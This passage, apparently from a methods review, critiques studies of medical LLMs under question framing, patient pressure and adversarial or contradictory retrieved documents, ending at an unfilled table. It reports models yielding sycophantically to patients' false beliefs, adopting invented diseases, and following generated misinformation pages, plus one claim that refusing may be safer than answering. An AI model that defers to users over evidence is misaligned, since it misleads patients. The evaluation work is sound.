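baseline agreement − framed agreement = (p − q)²

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, baseline agreement is 60% and framed agreement is 56%, a gap of only four points, although the share of favourable answers differs by 20 points. If framing affected every question equally, the observed gap of 4.2 points would correspond to a shift of about 20 points. If framing completely reversed the answers to 4.2% of the questions and left the others alone, the average shift would be only 4.2 points. The true average could lie anywhere between these, and neither its size nor its direction can be determined from the agreement rate. To learn whether models lean towards the patient's view, a researcher would have to count the favourable answers under each framing.

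The baseline repeats the same question word for word, while the framed pairs differ in both their wording and the way they lean. Some of the 4.2 points could also come from rewording of any kind, such as changing "Does X work for Y?" to "Is X effective for Y?" A third condition with two differently worded questions that lean the same way would separate these effects.

Newer models vary from run to run too. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical claims with quotations, and ran the same test three times. On one measure, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5.

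Researchers sometimes try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero. Lowering the temperature makes answers more stable. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a small medical model answered 88% of exam questions almost perfectly consistently at a temperature of 0.3, but only 60% at 0.7. Its average accuracy hardly changed, at 71.7% and 70.1%. But answers can differ even at zero. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), rounding differences between parallel calculations can change one word early in an answer, which then changes everything after it. The paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 does not accept a temperature setting.

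Experiments that change the question need a control even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. When a model is almost equally likely to reach either of two conclusions, any change to the prompt can change its answer, even a meaningless one. At temperature zero, every such change in the answer looks like an effect of the wording.

### Few reviews, many comparisons

The standard error of the main coefficient is 0.015, which gives a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.78 to 0.83. The formula from the invented example, which treats every comparison as independent, gives the same standard error for 47,104 comparisons in each condition (5,888 pairs times eight models).

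But the comparisons come from only 368 reviews. Each review contributes 128 comparisons, which all share the same abstracts and the same comparison question for the judge. If framing matters a lot for some reviews and not at all for others, these comparisons partly repeat one another, and the real uncertainty is larger than 0.015. The main result probably holds, because the standard error would have to be more than seven times as large before chance could explain the drop from 76.2% to 72.0%. A much smaller increase could undermine finer results, such as differences between medical specialties. A researcher could check those by repeatedly drawing whole reviews at random and recalculating the coefficient each time.

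*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences by using a statistical mixed model, which gives each question and each language model its own starting level. The paper studies medical sycophancy, defined as a model giving in to a user's false claim over the correct medical answer. Its 1.2 million trials use only 500 questions and five open models. In conversations, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for an especially sycophancy-prone question as for an average one, and 5.6 times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average one. If framing effects vary this much between questions, the number of reviews in a test matters more than the number of answers.

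### Agreement is not correctness

Yun and colleagues measured consistency, so their main result doesn't show which answers were right. A model that answered "the evidence is uncertain" to every question would be useless but would have an agreement rate of 100%.

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) measured the consistency and accuracy of five small models, which are far weaker than current commercial ones. Each model answered 600 questions, each worded in five styles, including formal, simplified and role-play versions. Of these questions, 200 came from PubMedQA and were given with the abstract. The consistency score is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. Gemma 2 was the most consistent model, scoring between 0.845 and 0.888 on the three datasets, but the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. On 77 of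 the 200 MedQA exam questions, which came without documents, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Llama 3.2 was less consistent but more accurate.

A model can also give consistent answers because it ignores the evidence. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. The models whose answers changed least when questions were reworded often gave the same answers with the image removed, so they were not using it. A text model that ignores the abstracts and answers from what it learned in training could seem just as robust to framing. Running the model without documents would help detect this.

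In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that read pathology slides, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. Average accuracy can hide such changes because newly correct answers offset new errors, but the patients concerned still get different answers.

Some disagreement between the two answers in a framed pair may be correct. "Are there scientific studies showing caffeine is good for asthma?" and "Are there scientific studies showing caffeine is harmful for asthma?" are different questions rather than opposite versions of the same one. A good answer to the first would describe lung function, while a good answer to the second might describe side effects. Because the judge scores both answers on a single outcome, it could label the first "higher" and the second "uncertain".

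The negative versions can also be ambiguous. Someone who asks "Is inositol not worth the money?" may suspect that it isn't, or may be hinting that it is. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner.

These problems can't account for the whole result, because the effect also appears without the templates about harm and cost. The effectiveness and efficacy templates used for the comparison with plain language come closest to true opposites. Agreement on their technical versions fell by 4.6 points, slightly more than the overall drop of 4.2.

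### In a conversation, only the documents stay fixed

Framing lowered agreement by 7.7 points in conversations and 3.0 points for single questions. The gap generally widened from turn to turn, although GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, a small medical model, seemed to be exceptions. Yun and colleagues attribute this widening to sycophancy, or to early errors that grow as the model builds on them.

Part of the larger gap comes from the baseline, which was 3.0 points higher in conversations than for single questions, while agreement between framed pairs was 1.7 points lower. These changes roughly cancel, which is why Yun and colleagues found no significant difference in overall agreement. The conversations also use their own templates, so some of the difference may come from what the patient asks rather than the length of the exchange.

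By the fourth question, the model's prompt contains the abstracts and its own three earlier answers, which differ between the positive and negative conversations. If the model first told the hopeful patient that amantadine gives a modest benefit, its fourth answer may repeat this to match the first, however the fourth question is worded. The earlier answers are a mediator, as the retrieved documents are in a full RAG system. The 7.7 points therefore combine the effects of the last question, the earlier questions and the model's earlier answers.

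A researcher could separate these effects by saving both conversations and swapping their last questions. The model would answer the negative fourth question after the positive history, and the positive one after the negative history. This would show how much of the effect came from the history. The swap is a fair test of the mechanism, although patients rarely change their attitude so abruptly.

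Ping and colleagues measured how much supplied evidence protects a model from a user's false claims in conversation. In half of their trials, the prompt contained the verified answer to the question, simulating perfect retrieval. The user stated a false claim either in the opening question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly.

| When the user made the false claim | Gave in, verified answer supplied (%) | Gave in, no verified answer (%) |
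|---|---|---|
| In the opening question | 1.34 | 3.73 |
| After the model's correct answer | 6.30 | 7.80 |

Even with the correct answer in the prompt, the models abandoned it in 6.3% of the conversations. The benefit of the supplied answer looks small in the bottom row, but the estimated odds of giving in were 2.3 times as high without it in the mixed model. The percentages and the mixed model probably differ because a conversation counted only if the first answer was correct. The supplied answer helps models get harder questions right at first, so more of those questions stay in the test and the simple percentages compare different sets. The two rows also count different events, wrong answers that match the user's claim in one and reversals of a correct answer in the other.

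The results are far worse without documents and with a pushier patient. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief for five turns. The models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of answers to the opening question and 75.7% of answers to the last. We can't conclude from this that abstracts would have prevented most of the failures, because the *MedPRESS* patients argue and finally demand agreement, while the patients in the framing experiment ask leading questions. The comparison is also limited because answers to those leading questions may be wrong without contradicting each other.

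### How far to trust the judge

Every agreement rate in the framing experiment depends on Gemini 2.5 Flash classifying the answers correctly. Yun and colleagues chose it by testing three Gemini models on the 216 MedEvidence questions that abstracts can answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.7% right, compared with 62.4% for the best model in the original MedEvidence study. They argue that this task was harder than judging, because the model had to combine several abstracts and choose among five options, whereas the judge reads one finished answer and chooses among four.

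That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because MedEvidence tests whether a model can interpret trials, while the judge has to recognise what a paragraph concludes. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so 66.7% is weak evidence of how often the judge mislabels an answer. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically check the judge's labels against human ones.

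Random errors by the judge would actually hide part of the framing effect. Suppose again that there are two possible conclusions, and that the judge mislabels 10% of answers at random. If the true agreement rate is A, the measured rate is

measured agreement = 0.82 × A + 0.18 × (1 − A) = 0.18 + 0.64 × A

The 0.82 is the chance that the judge gets both labels right (0.81) or both wrong (0.01). The 0.18 is the chance that it gets exactly one wrong, which makes a real disagreement look like agreement. With measured rates of 76.2% and 72.0%, the true rates would be about 91% and 84%. The models would contradict themselves much less often than the baseline suggests, and the framing effect would be 6.6 points instead of 4.2.

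Judge errors that depend on the question's framing would be more damaging. An answer to "How ineffective is amantadine?" may repeat the word "ineffective" even while rejecting it, and a judge that reacts to the word could choose the wrong label. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because it found that model judges relied more than medical experts on surface overlap with a reference answer and often missed errors that depended on context. In that comparison, the model judge accepted 270 of 743 answers and the experts accepted 220.

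The judge's comparison questions can also cause problems. The amantadine question is about the percentage of patients who improve, but the placebo-controlled trial with 141 patients reports average fatigue scores. The judge has to translate between the two, and may do so differently for two answers that mean the same thing.

Other researchers have checked their judges against people using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Ping and colleagues had two people, one of them a physician, label 480 trials, and their judge reached a kappa of 0.866. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a judge reached 0.957 against two physicians on 95 simulated emergency consultations. Those judges had the easier task of deciding whether a model had given in to a stated demand. *AI Consilium* (2026), a survey of the evidence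 on model judges in medicine, reports that even the best judge in one comparison with clinicians matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Researchers therefore need to check a judge on the exact label it will assign. For the framing experiment, two people could reveal a large bias by labeling a few hundred answers from both framings.

Yun and colleagues ran their judge, a Google model, at temperature zero. Google's models ignore that setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, according to documentation that *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites, so repeating the experiment with one of these models would not reproduce the original settings.

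### Newer models under pressure

GPT-5.1, one of the eight models in the framing experiment, is several generations old. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on descriptions of patients' illnesses instead of abstracts. A model read one of 1,391 cases and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding symptoms. The suggested diagnosis was correct, wrong but close, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that did not exist.

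| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient's belief was close but wrong (%) | Adopted an invented disease (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5 | 2.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3 | 26.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2 | 50.0 |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which seems to have helped. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the patient's close but wrong suggestion in only 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna in only 15.7%. Both more often switched to a third diagnosis, which a test that checked only for the patient's suggestion would miss.

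Two control patients serve as baselines. One asks a neutral follow-up question, and the other expresses mild doubt without naming a disease. Mild doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average, more than most of the patients who argued for a particular disease did. Neutral follow-ups caused the fewest changes for seven of the nine models, but not for GPT-5.6 Luna, so some of its 41.5% may reflect instability that has little to do with pressure. On MedQA cases, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 points of accuracy when the patient argued for a close but wrong diagnosis.

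Manoranjan and colleagues count any shift towards the patient's belief as sycophancy because the patient adds no clinical information. The changes of diagnosis are harder to interpret, because a model that abandons a wrong initial diagnosis after an objection may be right to reconsider. They also turned off the models' "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, so the results may not hold with those modes on.

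Pressure can also change an answer without changing its recommendation. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm with four framings. When the patient was anxious about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4% of cases but did not recommend a different treatment. ChatGPT and Gemini responded differently. No framing consistently brought the models closer to the expert team's decisions.

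These tests treat a change in the answer as a failure, but a model also has to change its answer when the evidence requires it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) examined models' ability both to keep an answer and to change it. The study added a claim supporting a particular answer to general-knowledge questions and varied only the claim's source. The two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models tested followed a wrong claim far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. When the user and the source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's answer.

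This may help explain why framing had a modest effect on single questions in the experiment by Yun and colleagues. Trial abstracts are a credible source, and a leading question has little influence beside them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model that reconsidered exam questions it had answered the same way every time. The model reversed 14.0% of its wrong answers when it was given opposing documents and told to play devil's advocate, 12.0% with the same documents and a neutral instruction, and none with the devil's advocate instruction but no documents.

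Shapira and colleagues also found that the models least influenced by users were the least influenced by reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's claim 21% of the time and the reliable source's claim 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. The model had first answered half of the questions incorrectly, and for these the added claim supported the correct answer, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. Instructing models not to defer to the user lowered both rates. A model could therefore get a high agreement rate in a framing test because it rarely changes its answers, even when an abstract contradicts what it learned in training.

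## Experiments that change the documents and keep the question

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, asked language models the same medical questions with no document in the prompt, with an unrelated abstract picked at random, with the top three results of a PubMed search, and with the source abstract.

GPT-4o wrote one question from each of the abstracts of about 8,500 Cochrane reviews published between 2010 and May 2025. The answer to each question is "yes", "no" or "no evidence". One question is whether antiplatelet drugs, compared with placebo, reduce deaths among people with leg pain from narrowed arteries. According to the review, they do, but GPT-4o-mini answered "no" when it had no document.

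| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Random abstract | 58.1 | 65.1 |
| Top three PubMed results | 79.9 | 75.2 |
| Source abstract | 91.6 | 93.2 |

The scores without documents reflect learned knowledge and some luck. "Yes" is the correct answer to 60.6% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have matched GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 did better. Its score rose from 59.1% on the least cited reviews to 79.1% on the most cited, probably because its training data mentioned the well-known reviews more often.

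The source abstract raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 31.3 points, which is roughly the most a document can add here because the abstract states the answer. The PubMed results added 19.6 points, or 63% of that maximum. Wang and Chen removed the source abstract from the search results, so the 11.7-point gap shows how much less the model gains from related articles than from the review itself, rather than a failure to find the right abstract. Some of those articles may have been close substitutes, such as an earlier version of the same review.

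The random abstract lowered the score by 2.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance in a sample of 500 questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that performance fell much more when they added 20 unrelated documents to useful passages. One abstract about another disease is probably easier to ignore, and the prompt with the random abstract contained no useful passage for the model to overlook.

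Even with the source abstract, GPT-4o-mini missed 8.4% of the questions. Some of these misses may be mistakes in the answer key, since human reviewers agreed with only 85% of the GPT-4o questions and answers they sampled. The questions may also be easier than the ones people ask. When three reviewers wrote 75 questions from the same kind of abstract, GPT-5 answered 48.7% of them correctly without documents. The reviewers often asked whether any evidence existed, while GPT-4o tended to write questions that assumed it did.

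### Scores based on missed questions

GPT-5's scores with documents are less reliable than the table suggests. According to a note on the results, Wang and Chen extrapolated them from 500 questions that GPT-5 had previously answered wrongly. The PubMed score fits this calculation:

extrapolated score = 67.8 + 32.2 × share of missed questions that GPT-5 now answers correctly

GPT-5 missed 32.2% of the questions when it had no documents. If the PubMed results corrected 23% of those misses, the score would rise by 7.4 points to 75.2%. The paper's abstract reports a "23% accuracy gain" from PubMed results, which matches this share of corrected misses but none of the differences between scores in the table.

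Testing only missed questions hides the cases where documents turn right answers into wrong ones. In the earlier invented example, the abstracts corrected 20 of a model's 40 wrong answers but made five of its 60 right answers wrong, for a true score of 75%. A researcher who retested only the 40 missed questions would overlook the five new errors and report 80%. Some of the corrections might also be luck, because a model will sometimes get a missed question right on a second try without the abstracts.

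The same calculation can't produce the score for the random abstract, because retesting only missed questions can't lower a score, and the table shows a fall from 67.8% to 65.1%. Wang and Chen must have used another step that they do not explain. The table therefore does not show that GPT-5 uses search results less well than GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini's scores may have a similar problem. According to the methods section, the document tests covered questions that the model had failed, with no limit to GPT-5, although the note on the results mentions only GPT-5. The order of the four conditions is probably right because the gaps between them are large, but the exact sizes of those gaps are uncertain.

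### Giving the model the trials without the review

MedEvidence gives a model the studies behind a Cochrane conclusion and tests whether it reaches the same conclusion. Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the Cochrane reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong, nearly a fifth of the benchmark. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

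The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference", although a treatment with an uncertain effect might still help or harm.

DeepSeek V3 was also more accurate when the individual studies agreed with the review, scoring 92.5% when all of them did and 41.2% when none did. Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by giving DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and recording whether its answer matched the review's, so the comparison is partly circular. If a question has only one study, measuring agreement and testing the model are almost the same task, so DeepSeek V3 will usually be right where it found agreement and wrong where it didn't. The pattern can't be entirely circular, because the other models also did better when more of the studies agreed.

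A review can be right even though none of its studies agrees with it. Suppose two equally large trials each find a risk ratio of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.07. Someone who read either trial alone would say that it had not shown a difference. Pooling them keeps the ratio at 0.80 but divides the standard error by the square root of 2:

standard error of one trial = 0.15, pooled standard error = 0.15 / √2 = 0.106

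pooled interval = exp(ln 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.106) = 0.65 to 0.98

The pooled interval excludes 1, so the reviewers would conclude that the risk is lower with the treatment. A model that counts how many trials found an effect would answer "no difference". (This example is invented.)

Two of the questions that all 24 models missed show other kinds of errors. The first is whether draining the area after surgery affects how often patients develop lymphocysts (collections of lymph fluid). One trial reported more complications with drainage but less fluid on scans, and the other found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 described the conflict accurately and chose "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the results and found no difference.

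The other question is whether schools in the COVID-19 pandemic had more or fewer infections when pupils who had been in contact with a case took daily tests instead of staying at home for ten days. In the only study, the rate ratio for symptomatic infections was 0.96, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but mentioned neither problem. It also used the result for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

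Conflicts between studies can't be the only difficulty, because no model reached 60% even on questions that had only one study. Polzak and colleagues then tried a longer prompt that told the model to summarise each article, describe its design and patients, and grade the strength of its evidence. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3 lost nearly 20 points. It had to answer from its own summaries, which may have left out details it needed.

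### Copying an answer and weighing evidence

The two benchmarks test different skills. If the prompt contains the Cochrane abstract on amantadine, the model only has to find the sentence that describes the drug's benefit as "poorly documented" and choose the matching answer. Given the five trials instead, it has to find the fatigue result in each abstract, notice that the trials used different scales, judge whether the small improvements could be due to chance, allow for bias, and decide what the trials show together.

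A mistake at any of these five steps can change the answer, whereas a model that only has to find a sentence needs to get one step right. For example, if a model completed each of the five steps correctly 90% of the time and couldn't recover from an error, it would be right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

We can't attribute the whole 29-point gap between 91.6% and 62.4% to the difficulty of weighing evidence, because the benchmarks use different questions and models, and MedEvidence offers five answers instead of three. A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same questions twice, first with the review's abstract and then with the abstracts of its trials.

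The results do help with the dispute between Kim and colleagues, who found that poor search was a large part of the problem, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues, who mainly blamed the models. Models that answer more than 90% of questions correctly with the source abstract can clearly use evidence that states the answer. For questions that a published review settles, a retriever that finds the review should help a great deal. When only conflicting trials exist, many errors may remain even with better search. A system that retrieves single trials, as many PubMed searches do, will run into both problems, missing reviews and leaving the model with conflicting trials.

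Good search results do not always improve answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a question answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a device. Its collection contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of the queries, but retrieval did not improve the answers. On HealthBench, which scores health answers against criteria written by doctors, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a generator with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The generators may have underused good passages, or the passages may have added little to what the larger models already knew. The paper favours the first explanation but does not settle the question.

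The relevance of a cited passage also matters. Kim and colleagues found that 94.0% of Llama-3.1-8B's statements were true when they cited a relevant passage, compared with 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, the stronger model (97.1% and 95.2%), perhaps because it had already learned the facts in training.

### Helpful, harmful and misleading documents

The documents so far have been either relevant or irrelevant, but a web search can also return relevant pages that are wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave six models documents of known quality and also varied how the user framed the question.

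The 49 questions come from the TREC health misinformation evaluations of 2020 and 2021. The 22 from 2020 are about COVID-19, and the 27 from 2021 are about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. TREC assessors had labelled web pages as helpful if they were credible and agreed with the medical consensus, and as harmful if they contradicted it. Amirshahi and colleagues also used six sets of documents that a language model had written to look credible while supporting the wrong answer.

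Each prompt contained a single document or none. The user asked a neutral question, leaned towards the correct answer or leaned towards the wrong one. A language model then judged whether each answer took the correct side. These are GPT-5's scores on the 27 general health questions:

| Document in the prompt | User leans towards the correct answer (%) | Neutral question (%) | User leans towards the wrong answer (%) |
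|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| Helpful page | 96.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Harmful page | 47.4 | 43.4 | 36.5 |
| Most misleading generated set | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The document affected accuracy far more than the user's framing did. With a neutral question, GPT-5 answered correctly 98.7% of the time when given a helpful page and 43.4% when given a harmful one. Its accuracy without any document was 81.6%, so harmful pages often changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

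The effect of framing depended on the document, so a test with only helpful pages would have missed it. Without a document, GPT-5 scored 18.5 points lower when the question leaned towards the wrong answer than when it leaned towards the right one. The gap was 10.9 points with a harmful page and zero with a helpful page. Framing has little room to change a score that is already near 0% or 100%.

The scores without documents are imprecise because 66.7% is only 18 of 27 answers. The document conditions have more answers, such as 175 for harmful pages, but they cover the same 27 questions. The framings also differ in more than the user's belief. In some, the user cites a doctor and asks how the treatment works, and in others, the user doubts a claim they have heard. Some of the effect may therefore come from the doctor's authority.

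GPT-5 resisted misleading documents better on COVID-19. With a neutral question, it scored 80.2% after reading a harmful page and 31.1% after reading the most misleading set of documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more carefully to resist misinformation about COVID-19 because there was so much of it. The models may also have learned more about COVID-19 than about home remedies.

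A prompt with one wrong document is a severe test because the model can check the document only against its learned knowledge. Amirshahi and colleagues therefore paired helpful and misleading documents for GPT-4.1. On the general health questions, when the user leaned towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% with only a document from the most misleading set. Adding a helpful document raised the score to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on which document came first.

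Larger mixtures gave similar results. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. When eight of ten came from the most misleading set, it scored 4.35% on general health questions, even though the user leaned towards the correct answer. The majority always came first in these prompts, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of passages from that of their order.

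In another condition, a ranking program chose the ten passages, and more than 90% of them came from the misleading sets. Given these passages, GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutral general health questions correctly. Amirshahi and colleagues see this as evidence that retrieval is the main weak point. But their collection had six generated documents for every helpful one, and the generated documents made up about 78% of the total, so even a random selection would have been mostly misleading. The 13.0% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how a system would do with an ordinary collection.

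A fair test also needs documents that are surprising but correct, because a model that ignored every document contradicting its initial answer would do well on a test that contained only misinformation.

### Abstracts that contradict each other

Studies done in good faith can also disagree, as the amantadine trials do. *When Evidence Contradicts* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model receives conflicting studies together. The researchers turned the headings of consumer leaflets published by the Australian regulator for 1,476 medicines into six questions per medicine, such as how to take it and what side effects it has. The leaflets provided the correct answers.

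They then collected PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 for each question and chose three sets of five: those ranked most similar to the question, those that contradicted the other abstracts most, and those that contradicted them least. To score contradiction, they used a program to pair similar sentences from two abstracts and a classifier to estimate the probability that the sentences conflicted.

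Five open models answered with each set of abstracts. The score was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet and so, like ROUGE-L, is a poor guide to medical correctness. The paper reports an average fall of 18.2% from the most similar to the most contradictory set, but the scores it lists for the five models give a smaller one:

| Five abstracts | Average ROUGE-1 | Change from most similar |
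|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.131 | |
| Least contradictory | 0.118 | −9% |
| Most contradictory | 0.114 | −13% |

About three-quarters of the fall also occurred with the least contradictory abstracts, so contradiction can't explain that part. Both the least and the most contradictory abstracts probably fit the questions less well, because Javadi and colleagues chose them for contradiction without regard to similarity. Comparing these two sets with each other is a better test of contradiction, and the score was only about 4% lower with the most contradictory set.

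The scoring is another weakness. The prompt instructed the models to reply that the evidence was insufficient if the abstracts did not contain the answer. This may often be the right reply, since research abstracts rarely explain how to take a tablet, but it would score close to zero because it shares almost no words with a leaflet.

The classifier may have labeled some compatible findings as contradictory. If one trial finds that a drug works in adults and another finds that it fails in children, the results look opposed, but both can be true. The contradiction score for a pair of abstracts is the highest score among their sentence pairs, so one misclassified sentence pair can cause the abstracts to be labeled contradictory.

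Javadi and colleagues also set out to study outdated evidence. They found that abstracts from 2010 onwards had higher contradiction scores than those from before 2000, which may reflect the growth of research as well as changes in medical opinion. However, they did not compare answers based on old abstracts with answers based on new ones. Their formula for the most similar set gave extra points to newer abstracts, so that set may have done better partly because it was more recent. A direct test would ask the model the same question twice, once with an old guideline and once with its replacement.

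### Noise and misinformation in 2024

MedRGB, an earlier benchmark, shows how much the instructions can affect such results. For *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (2024), Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues took 3,480 questions from four of the MIRAGE datasets and varied the share of good documents in the prompt. In the noise test, the other documents came from searches for unrelated questions, and the model could reply "insufficient information". In the misinformation test, the others were relevant but contained altered facts, and the prompt warned that some documents might be wrong. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on BioASQ with five documents:

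| Good documents | Others unrelated (%) | Others altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 9.4 | 70.6 |
| 1 of 5 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
| 3 of 5 | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| 5 of 5 | 81.6 | 85.3 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 82.9% on BioASQ without documents, so its fall to 9.4% with five unrelated ones does not show that it lacked the knowledge. It replied "insufficient information" to 90% of the questions, although the prompt allowed it to answer from its own knowledge if it was certain. Wang and Chen's random abstract lowered the same model's score by only 2.2 points, probably because their answer options did not include a way to decline. The drop in MedRGB therefore reflects how cautiously the model responds to an instruction as much as how badly noise confuses it, and in medicine refusing to answer may be safer than answering wrongly.

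Altered documents did less damage than unrelated ones. Ngo and colleagues had changed the facts that answered smaller questions related to the main one, so a model could accept a false detail and still get the main answer right. Amirshahi and colleagues used misleading documents that argued for the wrong answer to the main question, which helps to explain the much lower scores in their experiment.

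Altered documents had the least effect on exam questions. With five documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% on MedQA whether all five were correct or all five were altered. On PubMedQA, where it answered fewer questions correctly without documents, it scored 59.4% with correct documents and 40.8% with altered ones.

The models rarely noticed the changes. When all five documents on BioASQ contained altered facts, GPT-4o-mini identified 13.6% of them as wrong and Llama-3-70B identified 8.3%. When all five were correct, both models accepted nearly all of them. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because it measures error detection separately from the final answer. A model that answers the main question correctly but accepts false details could still pass them on to a patient.

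### The order of the documents

The MIRAGE experiments tested whether the position of the evidence affects the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an old model. They used PubMedQA and BioASQ, where the researchers knew which abstracts held the answers. Accuracy was higher when the source abstract came near the start or end of the retrieved passages than when it came in the middle. This pattern matches the "lost in the middle" effect that other researchers had found with general questions.

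The MIRAGE test, however, grouped questions by where the retriever had ranked the source abstract instead of moving the abstract for each question, so the position and the question changed together. An abstract may rank ninth because its question is vague or because eight similar abstracts compete with it, and either could make the question harder. The retriever also usually ranked the source abstract first, which leaves only about 100 PubMedQA questions for all the other positions combined.

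A better test would keep the question and the set of documents fixed and change only their order. With ten abstracts, the researcher would run each question ten times, placing the source abstract in each position once and keeping the other nine in the same sequence. The researcher would also repeat some prompts unchanged as a baseline.

Amirshahi and colleagues came closer to this design by swapping the helpful and misleading documents in a pair. They concluded that order made little difference to GPT-4.1, because the confidence intervals mostly overlapped. In all three examples that they give, though, GPT-4.1 did better when the helpful document came second:

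| Questions and misleading set | Helpful document first (%) | Helpful document second (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General health, most misleading set | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| General health, second most misleading set | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| COVID-19, second most misleading set | 68.3 | 76.7 |

Each of these differences could be due to chance, but they all point the same way, so GPT-4.1 may give slightly more weight to the last document it reads. With only two documents, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 overlooks evidence in the middle of a longer set.

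Results from newer models concern prompt length more than the position of the evidence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 12 or 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-14B, on general questions. In a controlled setting, all three answered much better from the relevant evidence alone than from the same evidence inside a long prompt. On questions from HotpotQA, which often require facts from two documents, the full text led to better answers than retrieved extracts. Qwen3-14B scored 0.689 with the full text and 0.558 with the extracts, on a scale where 1 is best. A search that misses one of the two documents may hurt answers more than a long prompt does.

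Larger models seem to handle long evidence better. On MedEvidence, accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer, except for models with more than 100 billion parameters. This comparison mixes length with difficulty, because the longer sets of studies belong to different questions. None of these experiments tests a leading 2026 model by moving a medical abstract to different positions in a long prompt, so they can't show whether those models still make less use of evidence in the middle.

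The risk is smaller in the framing experiment by Yun and colleagues, whose prompts contain fewer than five abstracts on average and keep them in the same order for both wordings. The risk is greater for a system that puts 32 passages in the prompt, as MedRAG does by default. In such a system, rewording a question can also change where the most useful passage appears.

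## How far the results apply to systems that search for themselves

In a working RAG system, the retriever also receives the patient's question, so a change of wording can change which evidence the model reads. Fixed-document tests deliberately leave out this effect. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) reports experiments in which the size of the effect depended on the kind of change.

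The experimenters used 378 BioASQ questions and a collection of 14.9 million PubMed articles. GPT-4o rewrote each question to be more formal, more ambiguous, or padded with related but useless information. A program also added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words. The table shows the share of relevant articles that BM25 and BGE, a general-purpose vector retriever, ranked in their top five results.

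| Version of the question | BM25 (%) | BGE (%) |
|---|---|---|
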